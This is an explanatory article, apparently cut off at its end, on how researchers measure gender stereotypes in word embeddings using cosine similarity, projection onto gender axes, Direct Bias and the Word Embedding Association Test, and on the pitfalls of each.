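# Measuring gender stereotypes with cosine similarity in word embeddings: method, validity and pitfalls

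## What are word embeddings, and how could they contain a gender stereotype?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program computes it from the words that occur near that word in a large collection of texts (a corpus), so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this property to measure gender stereotypes. They collect words for women (she, woman, daughter) and words for men (he, man, son), and calculate which group's vectors are closer to the vector for a word such as "nurse", "afraid" or "ambitious". The calculation covers far more text than any team of people could read, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand what counts as a stereotyped sentence.

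The best-known example dates from 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did arithmetic with word vectors from news text. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), reports that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose closest occupation is "homemaker". The same vectors suggested that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. The textbook also notes that this kind of search usually returns one of its own input words or a variant of it, so programmers have to exclude those. "Doctor" therefore cannot come back as the answer for "mother", whatever the texts are like, so part of a striking result can come from the procedure.

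### From neighbouring words to vectors

Linguists in the 1950s, among them Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, illustrates it with a sentence about taking one's ___ to the vet, where "cat" and "dog" both fit the gap. Jurafsky and Martin use "ongchoi", a word that few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

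The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often words occur near each other. In Wikipedia text, "pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry" and 5 times near "digital", while "computer" occurs twice near "cherry" and 1,670 times near "digital". A row of such counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, is a usable vector, but it is very long and mostly zeros. Modern embeddings compress the information into between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Three methods of producing them matter most here.

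*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) extended skip-gram, a method in Google's word2vec software that turns a corpus into a long series of small prediction tasks. Every word starts with a random vector. The program then moves a window along the text, and when it reaches "tablespoon of apricot jam", it records "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair. It also pairs "apricot" with a few random words, such as "aardvark", to make false pairs. For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results to get the dot product, x. It converts x into a probability that the pair is real, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then shifts the vectors slightly to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for false ones. "Apricot" and "peach" have many of the same neighbours, so these shifts push their vectors in the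 same direction, although nothing in the procedure refers to meaning. Because almost every word occurs near "the", the program discards many occurrences of very frequent words before training. With the usual setting, a word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences.

GloVe, from Stanford, starts with the whole table of counts instead of a moving window. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) explains the reasoning with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about a twelfth as likely. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither. Words that distinguish ice from steam thus have ratios far from 1. To build such ratios into the vectors, the program adjusts the vectors until the dot product for each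 pair of words, plus a correction term for each word, is as close as possible to the logarithm of the pair's count in the table. Pairs with low counts get less weight, since a few joint occurrences may be chance.

Both methods treat a word as an indivisible unit, which leaves rare words with poor vectors and unseen words with none. fastText, described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016), keeps the skip-gram task but breaks each word into overlapping strings of three to six characters, with a mark at the beginning and end of the word. The strings for "where" include "whe", "her" and "ere". Each string has its own vector, and the word's vector is the sum of these plus one for the whole word. This helps most in languages with many word forms or long compounds, such as German, where "Tischtennis" shares strings with "Tennis". However,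 spelling can also affect a gender measurement. "Teacher" and "father" end in "her", so their vectors share components with the vector for "her" because of spelling rather than meaning. The training text probably outweighs this effect for common words but may not for rare ones.

All three methods produce static embeddings, which give each word a single vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Current language models compute a new vector for a word in each context (a contextual embedding), but Boleda notes that these models still have a table of vectors much like static embeddings at the bottom. Static embeddings are also still used on their own. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on text that includes a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, and they name interpretability and low computing requirements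 among the reasons to keep using them. Another advantage is that researchers studying a particular collection of texts can train static vectors on that collection alone.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles both the dot product, to 48, and the length of b, to 10, so the cosine stays at 0.96.

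The cosine is preferred to the plain dot product because it does not depend on the vectors' lengths. A frequent word has high counts with many neighbours, which makes its count vector long, so its dot product with almost any other word would be large. Dividing by the lengths removes this effect, but not every effect of word frequency. On the Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

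Counts are never negative, so cosines between count vectors run from 0 to 1. Vectors from word2vec, GloVe or fastText also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can range from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

### Direct and indirect association

Words in a text can be associated directly or indirectly. "Wrote" and "book" are directly associated because they often appear in the same sentence, which is called first-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "said" may never appear together, but they are indirectly associated because they appear near similar words, such as the names and pronouns that come before both. This is called second-order co-occurrence.

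The cosine between two trained vectors mainly reflects indirect association, because training moves words in the same direction when they have the same neighbours. It also reflects some direct association, because words in the same sentence share the other words in it as neighbours. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, one for its role in the middle of the window and one for its role as a neighbour, and researchers often add the two. Adding them also brings direct association into the cosine, because the cosine then includes the products of one word's middle vector with the other's neighbour vector, which training raises for words that occur together.

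A high cosine therefore doesn't show how two words are related. They may be synonyms, like "couch" and "sofa". They may also be opposites, like "hot" and "cold", whose vectors tend to be similar because people use both words to describe soup, water and weather. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), an introduction for social psychologists, glosses a cosine of −1 as "opposite meaning", which could lead a newcomer to expect such pairs to point in opposite directions. "Coffee" and "cup" can score high because they belong to the same topic, although a drink and a container have almost nothing in common. Words can also be similar because they have the same grammatical role, as "she" and "he" do.

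The width of the context window partly determines which of these relations dominates. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with the word "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With two words of context on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. With five words on each side, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", characters from the same books. A researcher who sets the window to five therefore measures a different relation between words and gender from one who sets it to two, often without meaning to.

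Durrheim and colleagues point out that words for women, such as "she", and words for men, such as "he", lie close together because both refer to people. A word's cosine with one group will therefore usually be near its cosine with the other, and the stereotype measure is the difference between the two.

That difference can come from neighbours that have little to do with gender. In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) break down the similarity between "nurse" and "she" by the neighbours the two words share. Some, like "woman" and "girl", are about gender. "Matron" refers to a woman, but also to someone in charge of medical care at a school. "Midwife" also raises the cosine, although by definition a midwife can be of either sex. They then trained vectors on English Wikipedia and listed the neighbours that most influenced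 the scores of several occupations. "Midwife" and "nurse", which are related to "physician" through medicine, did the most to pull it towards the women's words. "Billionaire" and "banker" were among the words that pulled "CEO" towards the men's.

Their remedy is to drop the cosine and use only the estimated direct association between an occupation and the gendered words. For all the types of vectors they compared, these scores correlated more closely with the share of women in American occupations than cosine-based scores did. This is good evidence for the remedy if the purpose is to recover who does which job, but weaker evidence if the purpose is to measure stereotypes. There is also a case for including indirect associations. People seldom state a stereotype outright, as Durrheim and colleagues argue, and a corpus may associate a group with a trait because the words for both appear in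 similar contexts, even if no sentence links them. A measure restricted to direct association would miss much of that. The cosine includes it, but also includes the associations with medicine and banking.

### What else besides a stereotype could produce a score

A stereotype is a widely shared belief about a group of people, for example that women are emotional. Social psychologists commonly describe it as an association between a category and a trait. Word embeddings capture associations between words, so they seem like a natural way to measure stereotypes. But a text can associate women with a word for reasons other than a belief about women.

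Suppose "nurse" lies closer to the women's words in some corpus. The score may reflect a stereotype if the writers shared a belief that nursing is women's work and it shaped how they wrote about nurses in general. But it may instead reflect a fact about the world, since most nurses are women, and a newspaper that reports accurately on nurses will print "she" more often than "he" even if its writers have no opinion about what suits women. In a collection of novels, the score may reflect neither, because a few nurses who happen to be women can fill hundreds of pages. The score then reflects how these books depict their characters.

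A gender association in the vectors may also be a by-product of training. Training starts from random vectors and uses random false pairs, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different results. Shared neighbours like "midwife" also affect a word's vector, and the word's frequency can too, regardless of its contexts. Training can also exaggerate associations that are in the text. Jurafsky and Martin cite findings that gendered words are more gendered in the vectors than in the statistics of the text. Sometimes even the direction of a score is puzzling. Durrheim and colleagues ask whether "first_lady" gets a masculine score because it is close to "president".

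We can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone, and comparing scores with outside data helps only partly. Scores for occupations correlate both with people's beliefs about those occupations and with the share of women in them. Because the beliefs and the employment figures resemble each other, either correlation is compatible with either explanation. Words like "afraid" or "gentle" are even harder to interpret, because there is no census data on what share of afraid or gentle people are women.

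How much this matters depends on what the measurement is for. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes two uses of embeddings: extracting the gender associations of a corpus and the society behind it, and uncovering biases encoded in a language model. Durrheim and colleagues find a similar split between social scientists, who look for patterns of stereotyping in texts, and data scientists, who want to remove bias from applications such as job search engines. An association that arose only in training is an error for someone studying a text collection, because it is not in the texts, but it is a finding for someone auditing an AI system. If a search tool uses these vectors to rank programmers' applications and places women lower, the harm is the same whether the association came from the writers' beliefs, employment figures or a quirk of training.

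Most studies with either aim treat gender as two categories, women and men. Rekabsaz and colleagues acknowledge that this neglects the broader meaning of gender and give practical reasons for using two categories. Vocabulary was one obstacle. Carlson and colleagues found that the 2014 set of vectors lacked some words that appear in their new Wikipedia-based set, such as "nonbinary".

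## How is a gender association score computed?

A word's gender association score is its average cosine similarity to a list of women's words minus its average cosine similarity to a list of men's words. A positive score means that the word is closer to the women's words. Researchers usually want to study a group of words, such as words for fear or work, so they average the scores of all the words in a fixed list, or lexicon, to get a lexicon score. They make many of the decisions that affect the result before they calculate any scores.

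### Choosing the vectors and the words

A researcher can download pre-trained vectors or train new ones. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used published GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. Because they had not trained the vectors themselves, they could not have adjusted the training to get a particular result, and other researchers could easily repeat the calculation with the same vectors.

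General web text is little help with a question about a particular time and place. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, studied how strongly Japanese texts associated women with home, work and politics over the twentieth century. They trained a separate skip-gram model on the books and magazines of each year from 1900 to 1999. Their source contained only sequences of up to five words, so they set the context window to four. To check the models, they compared each one's cosines for pairs of words with people's ratings of the same pairs. The correlation averaged 0.42 for similarity of meaning and 0.50 for looser association, and years with more text had better models. The 1999 model did much worse than the others, so they excluded that year.

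The next step is to choose two lists of gendered words, one female and one male. In two of their gender tests, Caliskan and colleagues used eight words on each side, taken from psychological studies. One pair of lists has "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter" against "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his" and "son". Sakai and colleagues used 20 pairs. Using several words gives less weight to the quirks of any one word. For example, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "man" can also be an exclamation, a word for people of either sex, or a verb, as in "man the station".

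Each word should also have a counterpart in the other list. If the women's list contained "daughter" and "sister" while the men's list contained only "he" and "male", any word about family life would get a feminine score, whatever the texts implied about women. Even well-matched lists can measure different things. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) describes two analyses of Reddit forums. One used words such as "femininity" and "mother" and their male counterparts, and the other used only pronouns. The purpose was to separate hostility towards male or female identity from hostility towards individual men and women.

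Researchers often take the lexicon from a dictionary that psychologists have already tested. Sakai and colleagues took 148 home words and 837 work words from the Japanese version of LIWC, which sorts words into topical and psychological categories. That dictionary has no category for politics, so they translated a list from another one. They then removed every word that lacked a vector in any of the 100 yearly models, so that changes in the score could not come from changes in the list. They also removed home words that specify a gender by definition, such as "housewife" and "husband". This left 85 words for home, 551 for work and 35 for politics. Putting five explicitly gendered words back into the home list hardly changed the results.

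Most studies lose some words because rare words have no vector or a poor one. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg et al., 2017) discarded 70 of 300 adjectives as too rare. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) scored 4,762 of 5,441 adjectives. The remaining words are mostly the more common ones. Any results from psychologists' tests of a full dictionary don't automatically apply to a version that has lost 40 per cent of its words, as the Japanese home list did.

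Many sets of vectors cover only single words, so phrases have no vector of their own. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) averages the vectors of the words in a phrase, so "hardware store" becomes the midpoint between "hardware" and "store". This brings in whatever gender association "store" has by itself. Caliskan and colleagues instead shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer", which also covers many engineers who have nothing to do with chemistry, and left out occupations that they couldn't shorten.

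### From cosines to a score

Researchers usually normalise the vectors first by dividing each one by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. This doesn't change the cosine between any two vectors, but it stops long vectors from counting for more than short ones in an average.

Suppose the women's list is "she" and "woman", the men's list is "he" and "man", and the lexicon consists of "gentle" and "brave". With invented cosines, the calculation looks like this:

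| | she | woman | women's mean | he | man | men's mean | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | .30 | .34 | .32 | .22 | .26 | .24 | +.08 |
| brave | .25 | .27 | .26 | .31 | .33 | .32 | −.06 |

"Gentle" is closer to the women's words by .08, and "brave" is closer to the men's words by .06. The lexicon score is the average of the two, (.08 − .06) / 2 = +.01.

Real scores are about as small as these. Chen and colleagues applied the same formula to GloVe vectors, with five words for each gender. They scored 124 words and phrases they had labelled as stereotypically female or male, such as "nail salon" and "gun shop". The female group averaged +0.073 and the male group −0.038. All 124 scores had the expected sign, although the weakest were only 0.003 from zero. Many of the words came from lists that already had strong gender associations in earlier work, which makes this agreement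 less impressive.

A word scores zero when it is equally close to both lists, whether or not it is typical of the vocabulary. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) note in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* that the gendered words, rather than the average of all words, set the zero point. If the average word in some set of vectors scored −.03, a word scoring −.01 would be on the men's side of zero but more feminine than average.

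### The same score as a projection

After normalisation, the cosine of two vectors is simply their dot product. Let w be the vector for a word in the lexicon. The score from the table is then

score(w) = ½ (w · she + w · woman) − ½ (w · he + w · man)

Taking the dot product with each vector and averaging the results gives the same number as averaging the vectors first and taking one dot product. If F is the average of the women's vectors and M the average of the men's vectors, this means

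score(w) = w · F − w · M = w · (F − M)

The same rule applies to the lexicon. If L is the average of the n lexicon vectors, then

lexicon score = (1/n) × [w₁ · (F − M) + … + wₙ · (F − M)] = L · (F − M)

In the invented example, the average of "gentle" and "brave" has a dot product of (.30 + .25) / 2 = .275 with "she" and .305 with "woman", which average .29. Its dot products with "he" and "man" are .265 and .295, which average .28. The difference is +.01, as before. For the Japanese work lexicon, with 551 words and 40 gendered words, one dot product replaces 22,040 cosines. The method also always gives two lexicons with the same average vector the same score, however different their individual words are.

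The vector F − M runs from the average of the men's words to the average of the women's words, and its direction is the gender axis. Projecting a word onto the axis means measuring how far its vector extends in that direction. For a word vector of length 1, this distance is the cosine between the word and the axis. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, write the relation between the two measures as

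score(w) = |F − M| × cos(w, F − M)

Averaging cosines and projecting onto this axis therefore give the same measurement on different scales. If |F − M| is 0.5, the projection of "gentle" is .08 / 0.5 = .16, an angle of about 81 degrees to the axis. The projection of "brave" is −.12, and the two projections average .02. The change of scale doesn't affect signs, rankings or correlations with other data.

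A word's score always lies between −|F − M| and |F − M|, so if a model places women's and men's words close together, all its scores will be small. Schröder and colleagues list values of |F − M| from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models and 25 pairs of gendered words. The highest value must come from vectors that were not normalised, because the averages of vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. But the variation supports their conclusion that raw scores from different models aren't comparable.

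Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, introduced the projection as a tool for sociologists. They subtract the vectors within each pair, such as "man" − "woman" and "he" − "she", and average the differences. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so with complete pairs and normalised vectors this gives the axis F − M with the opposite sign, and they treat the sign as a free choice. On this axis, softball and tennis were on the feminine side, hockey, boxing and baseball were on the masculine side, and soccer was almost at a right angle to it. An axis from several pairs matched people's ratings better than one from any single pair.

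Guilbeault and Desikan apply this method to 103,428 words and phrases in 12 language models, using five pairs. Their scores are positive for masculine words. Before combining models, they standardise the scores within each model by subtracting the model's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This gives each model the same influence. *Extending Challenge Sets* instead describes adding up eight raw scores, from four sets of vectors and two pairs of word lists. In such a sum, the vectors with the largest |F − M| tend to influence the total most.

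### When the formulas disagree

Small changes to the formula can break the equivalence. *A Holistic Indicator* averages the vectors in each list first and then takes one cosine with each average. This can change the score because a cosine also divides by the length of the average, which depends on how similar the words in the list are to each other. Suppose "she" and "woman" have a cosine of .62, while "he" and "man" have a cosine of only .28. The women's average then has length 0.9 and the men's average has length 0.8. "Gentle" gets .32 / 0.9 − .24 / 0.8 = +.06 instead of +.08, and "brave" gets .26 / 0.9 − .32 / 0.8 = −.11 instead of −.06. The lexicon score changes from +.01 to about −.03, so the lexicon now counts as masculine instead of feminine because the men's words are less similar to each other. When a lexicon score is this close to zero, it's worth calculating both versions. Garg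 and colleagues depart further from the formula by comparing distances instead of cosines.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, object to normalising the vectors at all. Skip-gram and GloVe fit dot products, not cosines, to the text, so the vectors' lengths are part of what the program has learned. Suppose a word's vector has length 3 and its dot product is 6 with both "woman" and "man", which makes the word neutral by dot product. If the vector for "woman" has length 4 and the one for "man" has length 5, the cosines are .50 and .40, and the word gets a score of +.10.

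An alternative score, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the dot product of the unnormalised word vector with a gender axis of length 1. It preserves the link to the counts in the text, which helps researchers check whether training exaggerated an association. However, doubling the length of a word's vector also doubles its score, so words with long vectors have more influence on a lexicon average. This may not suit a researcher who wants every word to count equally.

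### Principal components and Direct Bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the "homemaker" analogy, also used a gender axis, which in its simplest version is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". When they projected occupations onto it using vectors trained on Google News, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he".

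"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" used ten pairs to make the gender axis more robust. Three consist of pronouns (she/he, herself/himself and her/his), two of family words (mother/father and daughter/son) and one of first names (Mary/John). The other four are woman/man, girl/boy, female/male and gal/guy. To test the pairs, the researchers asked online workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing". They then checked whether each word was closer to the expected member of a pair. For she/he, this was true of 92 per cent of the definitional words and 89 per cent of the stereotypical ones. For Mary/John, it was true of only 75 per cent of the definitional words.

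They calculated the first principal component of the ten differences instead of their average. This component is the direction along which the differences vary most. It accounted for most of the variation, far more than the first component of ten random vectors does. If all the pairs differ in roughly the same direction, the first principal component is close to the average of the differences.

If the differences between paired words point in different directions, averaging cosines and projecting onto the first principal component can give completely different results. Schröder and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. In one version of it, two women's words are at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their male counterparts are at (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4). Their average, (2, 0), is horizontal, but they vary most vertically, so the first principal component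 is vertical. A word that points straight up is equally close to both lists, so its averaged cosines give a score of 0, but it lies on the principal component. A word that points right is as close to the women's words as possible, but its projection onto the principal component is 0.

Real word pairs are unlikely to cause a problem this severe, but Schröder and colleagues found a milder case in BERT, a language model from Google. With 25 pairs, the first principal component mostly reflected two pairs that differed from all the others. When they removed those two, the component represented the remaining pairs better. They recommend checking how well the component correlates with the individual pairs. Averaging the differences is less sensitive to this problem because it gives every pair the same weight.

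With the axis g, Bolukbasi and colleagues define the Direct Bias of a set N of words that should be neutral:

Direct Bias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here |N| is the number of words in N, the sum covers every word w in it, and c determines how strict the measure is. With c = 0, every word counts as 1 unless it is exactly at a right angle to the axis. With c = 1, the formula gives the average size of the projections, regardless of sign. "Gentle" and "brave", with projections of .16 and −.12, then have a Direct Bias of .14, while their signed average is .02. The Direct Bias thus captures associations that cancel out in a lexicon score, but it doesn't show whether a lexicon leans towards women or men.

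For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the Direct Bias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender axis. However, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. Since absolute values don't cancel out when averaged, a good part of the 0.08 could occur without any gender association.

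### The Word Embedding Association Test

We cannot tell from a lexicon score alone how easily it could have arisen by chance. Caliskan and colleagues addressed this with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two lexicons. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People tend to be faster when a pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, fits their associations.

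WEAT needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, for example maths words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example men's words and women's words. For each target word w, it starts with the familiar difference:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Caliskan and colleagues put the men's words first in their maths and science tests, so a positive s there means closer to men's words, the reverse of the gender association score. The test statistic adds up the values in each target set and subtracts:

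s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over all x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Suppose X contains "brave" and "bold", with values of +.06 and +.04, and Y contains "gentle" and "kind", with values of −.08 and −.02. The test statistic is the sum for X minus the sum for Y, which is .10 − (−.10) = .20.

A permutation test then examines whether the division into X and Y matters. The program pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time:

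p = share of divisions (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)

The four words can be divided in six ways, which give statistics of .20, .08, .04, −.04, −.08 and −.20. None is greater than .20, so p is 0 by this formula, or 1/6 if the original division counts as well. Four words are too few for a meaningful test. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions. With 25 in each, there are about 126 trillion, so a program has to sample them or use an approximation. Caliskan and colleagues describe the test as permuting the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words.

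The last quantity is the effect size:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all target words

In the example, the means are .05 and −.05, and the standard deviation of the four values is .055, so d = .10 / .055 = 1.83. Schröder and colleagues prove that d lies between −2 and 2 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than that number and gives d = 1.58 for the same four words. With 16 target words the difference is only about 3 per cent, but it can explain why two programs give slightly different results for the same data.

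Caliskan and colleagues first ran WEAT on a question with a known answer. People find flowers more pleasant than insects, so a working test should find the same in the vectors, and it did. They then ran three gender tests, and repeated everything with word2vec vectors from Google News:

| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target set | d, GloVe | p, GloVe (rounded up) | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
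| flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| men's names / women's names | career / family | 8 | 1.81 | .001 | 1.89 |
| maths / arts | men's words / women's words | 8 | 1.06 | .018 | 0.97 |
| science / arts | men's words / women's words | 8 | 1.24 | .01 | 1.24 |

In all three gender tests, the attribute sets also had eight words each. Men's names such as "John" and "Paul" were relatively closer to words like "salary" and "office", and women's names such as "Amy" and "Lisa" to words like "wedding" and "parents". Maths and science words were closer to men's words than arts words were. These results are relative, so the maths result could arise entirely because arts words are closer to women's words, even if maths words are equally close to both. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing d with effect sizes from psychology, because the "subjects" in WEAT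 are words, not people. In a separate analysis, they compared scores for occupations with employment figures.

The flowers result shows that WEAT can detect a strong association that everyone agrees on, but not that a gender result comes from a stereotype. One reason for caution is that the science list includes "Einstein". Because Einstein was a man, his name could be close to the male words whatever the texts imply about women in science. The arts list includes "Shakespeare", also a man, which probably offsets some of this effect.

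The career test also differs from the other two in that its target words are names and its attribute words are about career and family. Its s therefore measures whether a name is closer to career words, not whether a career word is closer to men. Swapping the targets and attributes would not change the numerator of d, which, by the same algebra as before, equals (average of X − average of Y) · (average of A − average of B). But the standard deviation in the denominator covers only the target words, so the swap could change both d and p.

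## What have studies found with emotion, action and trait words?

Researchers can't check scores for "cheerful", "brave" or "protect" against employment figures, so they rely more on repeating the measurement with other lexicons, gendered words and vectors. Some studies of emotion, trait and action words ran many of these checks, while others ran almost none. The checks matter because two large studies of personality traits got results with opposite signs.

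### Positive and negative words

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, measured whether positive language lies closer to words for women or to words for men. Earlier studies had often used only 50 pleasant and unpleasant words. Rozado took 3,623 words labelled positive or negative in the Harvard General Inquirer dictionary and projected them onto several gender axes. One axis ran from words like "male" and "men" to words like "female" and "women", and another from men's to women's first names. He used seven published sets of vectors (one from word2vec, four from GloVe and two from fastText), trained on texts that included news, Wikipedia, Twitter and general web text.

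In most of these sets, positive words tended to lie nearer the feminine end of the axes and negative words nearer the masculine end. Readers of the earlier literature might have expected the reverse, since 19 of the 26 papers Rozado found on gender bias in embeddings described a bias against women and none considered one against men. The tendency was mild. The GloVe vectors from Twitter showed no overall gender difference, and the result on the first-name axis was close to neutral in five of the seven sets.

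Rozado first tested the method on axes with an obvious answer, such as disease to health and dictatorship to democracy, and positive words fell on the side of health and democracy as expected. He then repeated the main analysis with 16 other lexicons, and the results from different lexicons had an average correlation of .84. That average covers all the axes in the study, including wealth, age and looks, so two lexicons could agree well overall and still disagree about gender. For example, the 50-word list from earlier studies showed no difference between the male and female ends of the main gender axis, while with the larger lexicons, positive words generally fell on the female side.

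He also removed a random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the words that defined each axis, 500 times for each share. Removing a quarter of the words hardly changed the results. Larger cuts often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them. This is good evidence that no single word produced the result, but weaker evidence that the choice of gendered words doesn't matter, because a shortened list of first names doesn't test other kinds of gendered words.

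Rozado concludes that concern about bias against women in these vectors is perhaps overstated. An average over thousands of words can't establish that, because the same kind of vectors also link men's names with career words. A program that ranks job applicants would depend more on words about work than on the average positive word. Rozado points out that "programmer" and "engineer" are closer to men's words, but so are "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". The words labeled negative also include both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate", and a group whose words are close to "sufferer" may be getting sympathy.

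Psychologists had found that people judge women more favourably than men on average (the "women are wonderful" effect). In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore expected words for women to be closer to good words than words for men are. They trained fastText vectors on seven English corpora totalling more than 65 million words. The corpora covered children's speech, parents' speech to children, adults' telephone calls, and separate collections of books and of film and television transcripts for children and for adults. In a WEAT with 14 good and 14 bad words, the average effect size was 0.53 in the expected direction. Six of the seven corpora showed an effect in this direction, though few of the individual results were significant, and the effect was slightly reversed in children's films and television.

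The bad words included "torture", "murder", "abuse", "killer" and "kill", and the good words included "fun", "laughter" and "cheerful". If most of the violent characters in these books and films are men, words for men will be closer to the bad words, even if the texts otherwise describe men as favourably as women.

### Particular emotions

A division into positive and negative can hide large differences between emotions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Gender Bias in Social Perception and Judgement*, studied 12,251 Chinese words with skip-gram vectors from Baidu Encyclopedia, an online reference work similar to Wikipedia. A published dictionary gave the emotion, sentiment and part of speech of each word. Li and colleagues give masculine words positive values, so the signs here are reversed:

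| Emotion | Number of words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| happiness | 99 | +.130 |
| sadness | 917 | +.089 |
| astonishment | 976 | +.083 |
| fear | 538 | +.025 |
| good (praise, respect, love) | 4,858 | +.003 |
| anger | 169 | −.025 |
| disgust | 4,694 | −.030 |

Positive words averaged +.017 and negative words −.034, the same direction as Rozado found. But words for sadness scored almost as far towards women as words for happiness. The result for negative words therefore depends on the lexicon, since one made up mostly of sad words would lean towards women in these vectors and one made up mostly of disgust words would lean towards men.

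The differences are small. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap between positive and negative words is about 2.5 per cent of the scale's length, and the gap between happiness and disgust is 8 per cent. Even the smaller gap is statistically significant because there are more than 9,000 positive and negative words. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the most masculine and most feminine words set the two ends. Zero is therefore the midpoint between two extreme words, so only the order of the emotions and the distances between them are informative, not the signs of their scores.

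Their formula also differs from the usual one. They divided each word's mean cosine with the men's words by its mean cosine with the women's words, after adjusting for the totals over the whole vocabulary. Ratios exaggerate differences between small numbers. Cosines of .04 and .02 differ by as much as .34 and .32, but before that adjustment the first pair gives a ratio of 2 and the second gives 1.06. A word that has little to do with people can therefore get an extreme score. The words scored as most masculine included those for "invincible" and "army horse", and those scored as most feminine included those for "bloom" and "twin flowers".

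Li and colleagues tested whether the averages differed between groups of words, but they don't report repeating the analysis with other vectors, another emotion dictionary or other gendered words. They conclude that society perceives women as either happy or sad, and support this with a study of emotion in films and books that used cosines in a different way. But a cosine between "sad" and "she" can't show who is sad. The woman may feel the sadness, cause it or comfort someone else.

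### Happiness in stories

In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) followed the happiness of female and male characters through 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. They averaged the Google News vectors for words such as "success", "luck" and "joy", and subtracted the average for words such as "failure", "sad" and "tear". A word's happiness score is its cosine with the resulting direction. The program averages the scores of the words in each sentence of a synopsis, or each paragraph of a book or script, and assigns the result to the characters named there. The method takes gender only from the characters' names and does not compare emotion words with gendered words.

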